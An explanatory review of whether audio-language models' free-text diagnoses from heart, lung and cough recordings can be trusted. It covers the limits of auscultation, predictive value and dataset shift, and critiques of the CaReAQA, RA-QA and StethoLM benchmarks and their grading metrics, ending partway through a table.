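# Free-text diagnoses from heart, lung and cough recordings: what would show that they can be relied on

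## Body sounds, the models that describe them, and what has to be shown

Auscultation is the practice of listening to the heart, lungs or other parts of the body, usually through a stethoscope. Clinicians have done it for two centuries, and software now does some of it too. Most of that software gives a fixed output, which is one of a small set of predefined results, such as "murmur" or "no murmur". An audio-language model instead takes a recording and a written question and generates a free-text answer, which can range from "yes" to a paragraph that names a disease and gives reasons for suspecting it. The reliability of such a paragraph depends on both the model and the sounds, which carry less information about disease than people outside medicine tend to assume.

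### What the sounds can and cannot indicate

Crackles are explosive noises that last less than 25 milliseconds. Fine crackles last about 5 milliseconds and occur when small collapsed airways or air sacs snap open, according to *Deep learning-based lung sound analysis for intelligent stethoscope*. Coarse crackles probably come from air bubbles in larger airways. Wheezes are longer, musical sounds made by air passing through narrowed airways. Rhonchi are similar to wheezes but sound like snoring, and are common in small children with a lot of mucus. Stridor is a harsh, high-pitched sound from the upper airway.

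None of these sounds is specific to one disease, because each reflects a mechanical event that several diseases can cause. *The coming era of a new auscultation system for analyzing respiratory sounds* links fine crackles to interstitial pneumonia, scarring of the lungs and congestive heart failure, and coarse crackles to chronic bronchitis and pneumonia. Healthy people can have crackles too. Aviles-Solis, Jácome and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and clinical associations of wheezes and crackles in the general population*, recorded the lungs of 4,033 adults in Tromsø, Norway. *Chest auscultation* (Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp, 2026) reports that 18% of participants in that survey had wheezes and 13% had crackles. Crackles were more common with age, found in 5% of people in their forties and 20% of those aged 70 or more.

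Finer detail helps somewhat, because trained listeners can often tell the coarse crackles early in the breath that are typical of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) from the fine, late crackles of pneumonia. But listeners given the same lung recording often disagree about what they hear, and the sounds themselves change with how deeply the patient breathes.

A murmur is a sustained noise between heartbeats, mostly from turbulent blood flow through a valve. It may be a sign of valve disease, or it may be harmless, in which case doctors call it innocent. The best evidence on ordinary adults comes from *Heart murmurs in the general population* (Davidsen, Andersen and colleagues, 2025), which compared recordings from 2,082 people with echocardiography, the ultrasound examination that serves as the reference standard (the best available test) for valve disease. Doctors heard a murmur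 in 487 people, and only 28.5% of those had significant valve disease. Of the 392 people with significant valve disease, 139 had an audible murmur. But all 45 people with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, had a murmur.

The same study shows how much a diagnosis depends on information outside the recording. A murmur meant a 10% chance of valve disease in a woman under 70 with no previous heart attack, but a 67% chance in a man of 70 or older who had had one. A model given just the sound can tell these two patients apart only by whatever traces age and sex leave in the audio.

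Coughs are even harder to diagnose by sound, though people can describe them fairly well. In children, a barking cough suggests croup or a floppy windpipe, and a wet one suggests sinusitis, a lingering bacterial bronchitis or permanently widened airways, according to *What is chronic cough in children?*; *History Taking as a Diagnostic Tool in Children With Chronic Cough* adds tics to the causes of a barking cough. A whoop helps identify whooping cough when it is present, but *A retrospective study on pediatric pertussis* found that many infected infants under six months do not whoop. Smith, Ashurst and colleagues (2006), in *The description of cough sounds by healthcare professionals*, played nine coughs from adult patients to 53 respiratory doctors, nurses and therapists. The listeners were right about mucus 76% of the time, about wheeze 39% of the time, and about the diagnosis, which they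 picked from a list of eight, 34% of the time. The words they chose grouped the coughs by acoustic quality, not by disease.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both start from the patient's true condition, which is the thing the clinician does not know. A clinician holding a positive result needs the positive predictive value: the share of people with a positive result who really are ill. This depends heavily on how common the illness is among the people tested. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and use it on 1,000 people:

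| | Half are ill | 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 500 | 50 |
| Ill, with a positive result | 450 | 45 |
| Well, with a positive result | 50 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 of 500, or 90% | 45 of 140, or about 32% |

The right-hand column is close to ordinary practice. Melbye and colleagues cite a study of 2,820 primary care patients with a new cough, of whom 140, or 5%, had pneumonia on X-ray. Doctors heard crackles in 59% of the patients with pneumonia and 7% of those without. Roughly 83 patients with crackles therefore had pneumonia and 187 did not, so fewer than a third of the patients with crackles had pneumonia.

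*Digitally recorded and remotely classified lung auscultation compared with conventional stethoscope classifications* reports that crackles or wheeze had a positive predictive value of 91% for childhood pneumonia. Most of the children in that comparison were enrolled because they had pneumonia. In a clinic where 5% of children had pneumonia, the same sensitivity (61%) and specificity (85%) would give a positive predictive value of about 18%.

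Researchers sometimes mix these measures up. In *Should the ultrasound probe replace your stethoscope?*, ultrasound found fluid in the lungs of 307 critically ill patients, doctors heard crackles in 130 patients, and 86 patients had both. Those counts give crackles a sensitivity of 28% and a positive predictive value of 66%, but the paper swaps the two figures.

*The diagnostic accuracy of lung auscultation in adult patients* (Arts, Lim and colleagues, 2020) reports an overall sensitivity of 37% and specificity of 89% across 34 studies, though results varied widely between studies. With sensitivity this low, a normal-sounding chest rules out little. Listening did very well at one task, finding air or blood around the lung after an injury (sensitivity 70%, specificity 99%). Crackles were weak evidence of heart failure (64% and 66%). These results are for human listeners. An algorithm may pick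 up features that people miss, but it still works from the same ambiguous events in the chest.

### Why developers want sentences

Interpreting these sounds takes years of practice, and many clinics have nobody with that experience. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) begin with this shortage in *StethoLM*, which introduced the model of that name, and then criticise fixed outputs. Besides sorting recordings into "murmur" and "no murmur", clinicians describe what they hear, compare today's recording with an earlier one, weigh up diseases that sound alike and explain their reasoning. A classifier trained to produce one label does none of these other tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for open-ended answers in *CaReAQA*. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Level Multimodal Question Answering from Multi-Site Auscultation Recordings*, want clinicians to be able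 to ask targeted questions about a patient's whole set of recordings, taken at several points on the chest.

The arguments about varied questions, explanations and comparison over time are specific to free text. The shortage of listeners is a reason to automate in general, since a fixed output would also help a clinic with no skilled listener. The shortage is also a reason for caution about free text, because a clinic with nobody able to interpret the recording has nobody to notice that the sentence mentions a crackle that isn't there. Melbye and colleagues raise a related worry about stethoscopes that propose diagnoses. The physician has seconds to judge a suggestion that he or she may not be able to understand, and remains fully responsible for the decision. The CaReAQA developers state that their model is not intended for direct clinical use.

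### From recording to sentence

Most audio-language models share the three-stage design that *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) describes, with an audio encoder, a projector and a language model.

Before the first stage, software usually converts the recording into a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis, pitch along the other and loudness shown as brightness. A wheeze appears as horizontal bands. The audio encoder, a neural network that has usually already been trained on other recordings, turns the grid into a sequence of numerical vectors. The projector converts these into vectors of the same size as those the language model uses for words, so the model can process them like extra words in the prompt. This step can compress the recording severely, as in StethoLM, which reduces a ten-second clip to four vectors.

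The language model then writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. If *x* is the recording, *q* the question and *y* an answer of *L* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product of one term per token:

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid y_{<j},\, x,\, q)$$

Here $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens already written. Each new token depends on the recording, the question and the answer so far, and two of those three are text. The language model learned from a large amount of writing which words tend to follow which. If the audio vectors carried no information, every term in the product would still have a sensible value, and the answer would still be grammatical, use correct terminology and be plausible for a typical patient.

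The question can supply much of the answer's content too. "What type of murmur is present?" implies that there is a murmur. Once the model has written "systolic" (during the heart's contraction), the next word will almost certainly be "murmur", whatever is on the recording. If an early word is wrong, the model fits the rest of the sentence to it.

Training on recordings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. During training, developers adjust the model to give high probability to every word of a reference answer, which is treated as correct. In "a systolic murmur is audible over the mitral area", perhaps only "systolic" and "mitral" require the recording, and the model can predict the other words from the question and ordinary usage. It can improve a good deal on the training objective by getting better at predicting those other words.

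Wu and colleagues use a variant that leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds a term computed from the audio at intervals between its layers. They multiply this term by a learned gate, $\tanh(\alpha)$, partly to preserve what the model learned from text. When the gate is zero, the audio term vanishes and the model still answers the question, but as an ordinary language model that makes no use of the recording.

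Useful detail can also be lost earlier, in the encoder. Many audio-language models use an encoder built for speech recognition, which may be a poor fit for sounds without words. To find the stage at which acoustic information is lost, *Where Does the Sound Go?* compares five encoders and then also trains the language model.

In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight audio-language models the questions from three general audio benchmarks without the audio. The models kept 60–72% of their normal scores. The wording of a question can give away the answer, as in one that asked for the source of "the moo sound". Guessing also earns about 25% on these multiple-choice tests. On one benchmark the average score fell from 68.6% to 44.6%, so the models kept 65% of their score but about 45% of their advantage over guessing, which is still a lot without any audio.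 *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) reports a similar result on the same benchmark, 49.8% with thirty seconds of silence in place of the sound, although Foo and colleagues warn that silence can itself disturb a model's output.

These benchmarks contain speech, music and everyday noises, so the percentages do not carry over to stethoscope recordings. Careful question-writing can also reduce the problem. *MedMosaic* (Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) uses medical audio questions designed to be unanswerable from medical knowledge alone, with ten options each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model and the best of the 13 tested, scored 67% on coughs, 62% on heart sounds and 53% on lung sounds. Guessing would score 10%, so the model was probably using some information from the sound. Still, fluency is no evidence of grounding, which is the degree to which an answer depends on the recording.

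### Three ways the data can change

A model can be well grounded on its developers' recordings and still fail elsewhere. Dataset shift is any difference in patients, devices or settings between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts these differences by cause, and three of its categories matter most for body sounds.

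In acquisition shift, a new stethoscope, a phone microphone or a noisier room changes the recordings while the patients' bodies stay the same. Prevalence shift means that a disease becomes more or less common but sounds the same as before. The two columns of the table above differ only in prevalence, and the predictive value falls from 90% to 32% with the same test.

Annotation shift occurs when labels change their meaning between datasets, so that the same recording would get a different label in each. Auscultation is prone to this because many labels come from human listeners, who disagree, and because terms for lung sounds do not match well across languages. Labels also depend on the threshold for disease. Davidsen and colleagues counted even mild aortic stenosis as significant disease, but counted leaking valves only when the leak was at least moderate. Another team could reasonably choose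 different thresholds, which would change the labels for some of the same hearts.

Each kind of shift needs its own remedy. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, explain that a light recalibration of a model's output probabilities can often correct for prevalence shift, but can do serious harm when the cause is a change in the images. They also found that comparing a model's outputs is a poor way to detect new equipment. With 250 mammography examinations, this detected a change of scanner 25% of the time, while nearly all the methods that compared image features detected it at least 80% of the time. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out that a change in prevalence also affects where to set the decision threshold and how to measure performance.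 Castro and colleagues see no clear solution for annotation shift, and suggest that the data may need relabelling.

Free text makes the prevalence correction harder. Recalibration needs a probability to adjust, and "findings suggest pneumonia" does not contain one.

### What an argument for the text has to establish

Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case to set out their reasons for trusting a system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific purpose and operating context. A safety case for diagnostic text written from a body sound has to establish four things, and establishing one does not guarantee the next.

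1. The text comes from the sound. If a tester removes the recording or swaps it for another patient's, the findings should change accordingly. A sound, location or diagnosis that the recording does not support is a hallucinated finding. Grounding is only a start, since an answer can depend on the recording and still depend on the wrong thing in it, such as the hum of one hospital's equipment.

2. Stated confidence is meaningful. Among answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right, a property known as calibration. When the recording is too poor to support an answer, the model should abstain, that is, decline to give one.

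3. Performance carries over. This calls for external validation, which means testing on patients from places, devices or periods that played no part in building the model. The test patients should also include a realistic share of healthy people.

4. Patients' care improves. Accuracy does not settle this, because a correct finding can set off an examination that the patient did not need. Melbye and colleagues mention a centre where, as referrals of children to cardiologists increased, the share found to have innocent murmurs rose from 60% to 84% between 2007 and 2013. Software that reported every one of those murmurs correctly could have sent still more healthy children for a scan. Finding out whether it helps takes a comparison of patients whose clinicians had the text with patients whose clinicians did not.

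## CaReAQA and RA-QA: how free-text diagnoses are trained and graded

Most of the published evidence on free-text diagnoses from body sounds comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of recordings and questions with reference answers, which a grader compares with the model's answers. Wang and colleagues built the CaReSound benchmark to train and test CaReAQA, and later groups have reused both the benchmark and the model's design. The meaning of a CaReSound score depends on where the reference answers came from and how the model's answers are graded.

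### Reference answers written without listening

CaReSound combines five public collections of heart and lung recordings. ICBHI contains lung sounds from 126 people, KAUH from 112 people and SPRSound from 292 children. CirCor and ZCHSound contain children's heart sounds, from 1,568 and 1,259 participants respectively. The original labels commonly give the patient's age and sex, the position of the stethoscope, the sounds present and the diagnosis.

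Because writing tens of thousands of questions by hand would have taken too long, Wang and colleagues gave the labels to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, and told it to write question-and-answer pairs as a clinician would. GPT-4o received only the text, not the recordings. It produced 34,792 pairs, with answers averaging seven or eight words.

Every gap and mistake in the labels therefore carries over into the reference answers. A model loses marks for reporting a real but faint wheeze that nobody labelled, and gains marks for reporting a wheeze that a labeller recorded by mistake.

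GPT-4o was also given the answer when it wrote each question, and several published examples reveal part of it. For example, "In which part of the chest were crackles detected?" reveals that there were crackles and asks only for their location, which the person holding the stethoscope already knows. Some questions can be answered without a recording, such as one whose reference answer is the textbook fact that fine crackles can point to scarred lungs or heart failure.

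Many of the pairs also come from the same people. ICBHI supplies 60% of the pairs, or about 164 questions for each of its 126 patients.

### How CaReAQA learned to answer

CaReAQA has the usual three stages. Its encoder is OPERA, a network that other researchers had already trained on unlabelled respiratory recordings. Wang and colleagues trained it further to cover heart sounds. The projector links the encoder to Llama 3.2, an open-weight language model from Meta with 3 billion parameters. Wang's team adapted Llama with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A training run took about a day on one graphics processor.

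Training could teach the model to report sounds that are not in its input. The model receives a random five-second excerpt of each recording, but the reference answer describes the whole recording. If a recording's crackles fall outside the excerpt, training still rewards the model for writing "crackles".

The other detail is that the developers altered some excerpts for variety, and one of the four alterations is a filter that suppresses everything below 3,000 Hz. Heart murmurs lie far below that pitch. Wu and colleagues, who later used the same benchmark, report that its lowest sampling rate is 4,000 measurements a second, and a recording made at that rate contains nothing above 2,000 Hz. Very little is left to hear after the filter, yet the target sentence still describes the murmur. Wang and colleagues did not test how much either detail matters.

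### How a program grades a sentence

Wang and colleagues used three measures. The first, BERTScore, estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model called BERT turns each token of both texts into a vector. The software finds the closest match in the model's answer for every token of the reference answer and averages the similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages. For a reference with tokens $r_1,\dots,r_m$ and an answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$:

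$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\cos(r_i,a_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,\cos(r_i,a_j), \qquad \text{BERTScore} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In this standard form, every token counts equally, whether it is "the" or the name of a disease. In one of CaReAQA's failures, the reference answer was "The murmur is graded I/VI" and the model wrote "The murmur is graded III/VI". On the usual scale, a doctor can barely hear a grade I murmur, while a grade III murmur is moderately loud. But most of the tokens match exactly, and the one that differs is another Roman numeral in the same position, so its vector will be fairly similar and the answer gets a high score.

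METEOR, the second measure, has the same weakness. It counts shared words, allowing for synonyms and different word endings, and takes account of word order.

Wang and colleagues added a third measure because a wrong diagnosis can be worded much like the right one. This measure, judged accuracy, is the share of the model's answers for which GPT-4o answered yes when asked whether the answer and the reference were "same/similar".

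This is a clear improvement on measuring similarity, but the judge gets little instruction. It is given neither the question nor the recording, and the prompt doesn't specify which differences matter, such as whether crackles on the left count as "similar" to crackles on the right. The paper says the test is whether the answers are semantically identical, which is a stricter standard than the one in the prompt. The developers don't report comparing the judge's verdicts with a clinician's. The StethoLM developers later examined how much such scores depend on the choice of judge.

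### Where the 86.2% comes from

The abstract of *CaReAQA* claims "86.2% accuracy" on open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but in the results table 86.2 is the BERTScore, which measures similarity of wording rather than correctness. The judged accuracy in the same row is 70.6%, almost 16 points lower. The abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning still has the claim.

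The results also differ widely between the five collections, which the overall figures don't show. The last column gives the judged accuracy of a program that ignores the question and always gives the most common answer from that collection's training data.

| Collection | Sounds | BERTScore | Judged accuracy | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCHSound | Children's hearts | 88.5 | 82.1% | 5.5% |
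| SPRSound | Children's lungs | 86.6 | 76.2% | 5.4% |
| ICBHI | Lungs | 82.2 | 72.5% | 12.0% |
| CirCor | Children's hearts | 87.2 | 49.1% | 1.8% |
| KAUH | Lungs | 74.7 | 23.9% | 20.5% |
| All | | 86.2 | 70.6% | 9.0% |

CirCor has a higher BERTScore than ICBHI even though its judged accuracy is 23 points lower. The program that gives the most common answer repeated one sentence for every CirCor question. It was right 1.8% of the time but still had a BERTScore of 75.3.

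KAUH's answers average two words, so they contain almost no standard phrasing, and the score depends mostly on whether the model gets the finding right. This makes the KAUH result more important than the dataset's size suggests. CaReAQA scored 23.9% on KAUH, against 20.5% for always answering "Normal". If a fifth of KAUH's 1,010 pairs were in the test set, the gap is about seven questions.

Wang and colleagues also tested a much simpler system, in which a trained classifier picked a label from a fixed list and the label was pasted into a prompt for an unmodified Llama. It scored 39.1% on KAUH, better than CaReAQA, but did far worse than CaReAQA on the other four collections. Its BERTScore on KAUH was only 31.8, about half the 62.5 for always answering "Normal", even though "Normal" was correct only half as often.

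Llama with no audio scored 7.8% overall, but this does not establish that CaReAQA uses the sound, because the two models also differed in training. CaReAQA had trained on thousands of CaReSound answers. The Llama without audio apparently had not, since its BERTScore of 49.4 suggests that it was unfamiliar with how the benchmark words its answers. The paper does not include the fairer comparison, which would train Llama on the same question-answer pairs without the sound so that it could learn both the typical answers and the hints in the questions.

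Some of the listed failures would be serious in a clinic. CaReAQA wrote "No significant cardiac abnormality detected" in a case where the reference answer was that the findings suggest heart failure. In another case it placed crackles on the front right of the chest when they were labelled as being on the left. Both answers are fluent, specific and unhedged. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to diseases that sound alike, rare conditions with few training examples, and noisy recordings.

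### Four collections the model had not seen

The 70.6% comes from new patients in the same five collections, recorded with the same equipment and labelled the same way. Wang and colleagues also tested CaReAQA on four other collections, with answers from a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy there averaged 56.9%, which they describe in the abstract as generalising well.

The average combines very different tasks. One was to tell from a lung recording whether the patient had COPD. CaReAQA scored 53.5%, which is close to chance, since always giving the more common of the two answers would score at least 50%. It scored 54.4% on Coswara, a collection of coughs, breaths and speech, where the questions asked about the person's sex and whether they smoked. It scored 46.5% on FluSense, where the task was to tell coughs from sneezes, sniffles and similar noises. Of these three tasks, only the COPD one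 is diagnosis.

The best result was 73.3% on heart recordings from 59 patients, with questions such as "Does the patient have Aortic Regurgitation?" Most patients do not have most valve diseases, so "no" could be the right answer to a large share of such questions. The result may still be evidence of transfer, but the table for the unseen collections omits the most-common-answer baseline that the main results table includes.

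### High accuracy when most answers are the same

In 2026 Wu and colleagues, a group led from ETH Zurich, used CaReSound to test a newer model that combines up to 30 seconds of sound from each place on the patient's chest. The model did better than CaReAQA on every measure they used, including BERTScore (0.952 against 0.942). On a stricter measure for open-ended questions, the share of answers that contain the reference answer, it got 42.6% and CaReAQA got 34.9%.

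The gap between 0.952 and 42.6% is partly due to the strictness of the second measure, which fails a correct answer if it is worded differently, and partly due to the scale of BERTScore. In the same table, three general-purpose audio models had BERTScores between 0.86 and 0.90, but their answers contained the reference only 4–7% of the time. A score of 0.86 is therefore close to the bottom of the usable range here. BERTScores from different papers cannot be compared, because the scale also shifts with the software settings. In Wang and colleagues' table, general models scored between 37 and 57 out of 100.

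The yes/no questions show a different problem. Audio Flamingo 3, a general audio-language model from Nvidia, answered 85.0% of them correctly without any training on body sounds, which looks excellent. But its macro-F1 was just 0.545. F1 is calculated separately for each possible answer. For "yes", if *TP* is the number of correct yeses, *FP* the number of false ones and *FN* the number missed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

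Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, and that the right answer is "yes" for 130 of them and "no" for 870. (These numbers are only an illustration, and "yes" need not be the rarer answer.)

| | Correct "yes", of 130 | Correct "no", of 870 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
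| Always answers "no" | 0 | 870 | 87.0% | 0.465 |
| A model with Audio Flamingo 3's scores | 16 | 834 | 85.0% | about 0.55 |
| A model with the scores of Wu and colleagues' model | 109 | 826 | 93.5% | about 0.87 |

The 16 and the 109 follow from the published scores, assuming that every response was a clear yes or no. Audio Flamingo 3 got almost none of the rarer answers right, and a program could match its accuracy without using the recordings. The trained model was only 8.5 points more accurate, but it got about seven times as many of the rarer answers right. If the rarer answer is the one that reports a murmur, those are the cases that matter to a patient. Another general model, Qwen2-Audio, scored 17.8%, roughly what a model would get by nearly always giving the rarer answer.

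Wu and colleagues' results on KAUH are hard to trust because their training and test data may overlap. They list KAUH as 336 patients with one recording each, whereas Wang and colleagues count 112 people, because the KAUH team saved every sound through three different filters. Wu and colleagues divided 2,951 patients into training, validation and test groups, a total they could reach only by counting each KAUH recording as a separate patient. Unless they took some further precaution, filtered versions of the same sound could have ended up in both the training and test groups. KAUH supplies only 3% of the pairs, so this would hardly affect the overall figures.

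### One diagnosis, three ways of asking

Bertolino, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RA-QA*, built a much larger benchmark for respiratory sounds from 11 collections of coughs, breaths, speech, snores and stethoscope recordings. They filled in templates from the labels instead of having a language model write the questions, and a clinician reviewed the wording and the possible answers. This produced about 9 million question-answer pairs, nine tenths of them from one set of UK COVID-19 recordings. Their experiments used a more balanced selection of 148,037 pairs from 1,402 people.

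Each category label can appear in three question formats. A verification question asks for yes or no ("Is the diagnosis for the patient positive for COVID-19?"). A multiple-choice question lists the options. An open-ended question asks what the diagnosis is. A program grades each answer by finding the label in the text and checking it, so no second language model is needed to judge similarity. This works because the templates allow only a limited set of labels.

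Bertolino and colleagues trained a model in the style of CaReAQA on all of this at once. It is weaker than the original because its language model is GPT-2, from 2019, and its encoder stayed fixed during training. They compared it with classifiers that received the sound but not the question, and so needed separate training for every attribute and every format. The table gives the share of correct answers, excluding questions that ask for a number.

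| | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| CaReAQA-style model | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Sound only, using OPERA (best of three) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Sound only, simple classifiers | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The CaReAQA-style model answered 22% of open-ended questions correctly but had a BERTScore of 0.97. The selection has fewer than 3,000 distinct answers across its 148,037 question-answer pairs, so a model can learn the stock sentences almost perfectly and still put the wrong label in them.

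The simple classifiers in the last row are support vector machines, a method from the 1990s, working directly from the spectrogram. They got twice as many open-ended questions right as the language model and did at least as well in the other formats. The comparison favours them because each classifier is trained on a single attribute, which fixes the subject of the question in advance and lets the classifier learn which answers are common. Bertolino and colleagues treat these classifiers as a reference point, not a rival system. Still, the recordings and base rates together contain much more information than the language model's answers conveyed.

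Question format has its clearest effect on the ICBHI diagnosis questions. With recordings from the same collection and the same target, the CaReAQA-style model scored 0.84 when asked to verify a diagnosis, 0.59 when choosing from a list and 0.28 when it had to name the disease itself. Guessing accounts for some of the difference, since a coin toss gets about half of balanced yes/no questions right. But the 0.28 is the relevant score for a clinician who asks an open question, and a developer can report the 0.84 to make the model look better. The 0.84 also covers only diagnosis. Across all yes/no questions about ICBHI recordings, including those about the sounds and the stethoscope's position, the same model scored 0.24, which is worse than a coin toss.

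*RAMoEA-QA*, a follow-up by Bertolino, Zhang and colleagues (2026), suggests that better design can help. Its model chooses one of two encoders and one of two sets of language-model adjustments for each question. It reached an accuracy of 0.72 on a smaller selection of RA-QA data, compared with 0.61 and 0.67 for two CaReAQA-style models. This ranking is tentative because the test had only 256 questions with a category as the answer, and the better CaReAQA-style model's score varied by about 0.15 between training runs.

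The same study shows that BERTScore does not distinguish a good model from a bad one. The new model had a BERTScore of 0.90, as did LTU, a general audio model with an accuracy of 0.18.

LTU often declined to answer when given its normal prompt, so the researchers added an instruction to always provide an answer. That is reasonable for filling in a results table, but declining may have been the better response to a recording the model could not interpret. None of the measures described so far gives credit for declining, and BERTScore can score a wrong answer higher. *CaReCoS* (Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) found that answers with the wrong murmur shape and grade had similarity scores above 0.95, while a statement that the spectrogram was not enough to tell scored 0.90.

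### General models that read the spectrogram

A clinic could also skip specialised training and show a general chatbot a picture of the recording, called a spectrogram. Dietrich, McShannon and Rzepka (2026) tested this with GPT-4o on all 6,898 breaths in ICBHI, in *Evaluating few-shot prompting for spectrogram-based lung sound classification*. The model had to label each spectrogram as crackles, wheezes, both or normal. It was right 32.0% of the time, and 36.3% when the prompt also included labelled example spectrograms.

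The paper compares these figures with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A tougher comparison is with a program that always answers "normal", which would have scored 52.8% because 3,642 of the 6,898 breaths were normal.

The errors on those normal breaths are the most relevant to hallucinated findings. Without examples, GPT-4o reported crackles, wheezes or both in 2,371 of the 3,642 normal breaths (65%), and with examples it did so in 58%. Of the 506 breaths that had both crackles and wheezes, it correctly identified 8 without examples and 18 with them.

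When Dietrich and colleagues repeated a tenth of the tests, GPT-4o gave the same answer about crackles or wheezes 89–96% of the time, so a user who asks twice to check a finding will usually get the same answer, even if it is wrong.

The GPT-4o version in that study dates from August 2024, and later general models do better on some questions. *CaReCoS*, by Rajgarhia and colleagues, tested nine models on spectrograms of heart, lung and cough sounds. GPT-5.1 did best, with an average of 48.8%. It scored 13.0% on questions about labelled facts, such as the grade of a murmur or where on the chest it was recorded, and 84.6% on questions that call for clinical reasoning.

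GPT-5.1's 84.6% on the reasoning questions measures how often it agrees with another general model, Gemini 3 Flash, on points where textbook knowledge helps a lot. It does not show that GPT-5.1 reasons well about sounds that it can barely perceive. Gemini wrote and checked the reference answers because clinicians who can both listen and read spectrograms are hard to find. The grading was also more lenient for these questions. Rajgarhia and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 tended to give the most common textbook association and miss the alternatives. For a harsh murmur at the tricuspid area, it named a leaking tricuspid valve and overlooked a hole between the heart's lower chambers.

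The picture format does not seem to be the main obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.2% from spectrograms and 42.0% from the audio itself.

### What the benchmarks do establish

Training on body sounds makes a large difference. CaReAQA's judged accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 24.5% for the best general audio model in the same table. Some of that gain comes from learning what an acceptable answer looks like. Pengi, one of the general models, answered a question about auscultation findings with "feet maintaining mic". But learning the format cannot easily explain the yes/no results on CaReSound, where general models can also produce the right kind of answer. Wu and colleagues' model had a macro-F1 of 0.865 on those questions, and none of the three general models scored above 0.55.

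The recordings also contain usable information about at least some of the labels. RA-QA's sound-only classifiers got 44% of open-ended questions right, against 2% for random guessing. The true margin is smaller, because a classifier can do well on an unbalanced attribute by always giving the most common answer. Bertolino and colleagues do not report that baseline. Many of the attributes also aren't medical. A third of the pairs in their experiments come from snoring recordings, whose labels include the person's sleeping position.

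The best evidence that the written answers depend on the sound comes from Wu and colleagues' test of how long a recording has to be. They cut the maximum length from 30 seconds to 20 and then to 10. Macro-F1 on the yes/no questions fell from 0.865 to 0.826 and then 0.804. The share of open-ended answers that contained the reference fell from 42.6% to 39.5%, while BERTScore barely changed, from 0.952 to 0.946. If the model had been working from the question alone, a shorter recording should have made no difference.

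Removing up to two thirds of the sound lowered scores on the open-ended questions by three points, which is harder to interpret. Ten seconds may usually be enough to hear what matters, especially with several recordings per patient, or most of the correct answers may have come from the wording of the questions and patterns particular to each collection. Wu and colleagues also tried four other ways of encoding the audio, including one built for speech recognition, and the results barely changed, which fits either explanation. Testing the trained model with silence or a different patient's recording would help to distinguish these explanations, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report doing so.

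## StethoLM: diagnoses written when there is no sound

To find out whether StethoLM's written diagnoses depend on the recording, Wang and colleagues removed the recording in one test and replaced it with another patient's in a second. StethoLM kept writing diagnoses in both tests, and the grader marked many of them correct.

### How StethoLM works and what it scores

StethoLM comes from the Eindhoven group that built CaReAQA, and two people worked on both. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on StethoBench, a set of 77,027 instructions and reference responses. GPT-4o and similar models wrote these from the labels of 16,125 heart, lung and cough recordings. The recordings come from eleven public collections, and the developers kept four of those collections out of training.

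StethoLM has the usual three stages, with an encoder already trained on medical sounds. MedGemma-4B, a medical language model from Google with 4 billion parameters, writes the answer. StethoLM represents a ten-second clip with four vectors, and using eight did no better. Replacing the encoder with one built for general audio lowered accuracy by less than a point. The choice of language model mattered more, and using the smallest one tested lowered accuracy by 8 points.

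StethoBench has seven types of task. The table gives StethoLM's scores on new recordings from the seven collections used in training, with GPT-5 as the judge. A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings.

| Task | BERTScore | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 75.5 | 66.4% |
| Detecting a particular sound or disease | 70.4 | 47.9% |
| Explaining a diagnosis | 71.4 | 44.1% |
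| Comparing two recordings | 70.7 | 40.5% |
| Findings at one place on the chest | 72.0 | 36.8% |
| Writing a report | 72.8 | 36.2% |
| Differential diagnosis | 67.7 | 30.6% |
| All | 71.8 | 47.8% |

The 66.4% is hard to interpret because the developers don't report the score for always giving the more common answer. Reports have the second-highest BERTScore but the second-lowest accuracy, so they tend to read well but be wrong. On the project's web page, Wang and colleagues say StethoLM's outputs are for research only and not intended for clinical deployment.

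### The right recording, the wrong one and none

In one test, Wang and colleagues removed the audio. In another, they paired each question with a random recording from elsewhere in the test set, which would nearly always be another patient's. For comparison, the last two rows of the table show two models without StethoLM's training.

| Model and input | BERTScore | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
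| StethoLM, right recording | 71.8 | 47.8% |
| StethoLM, wrong recording | 63.6 | 31.9% |
| StethoLM, no recording | 57.8 | 28.5% |
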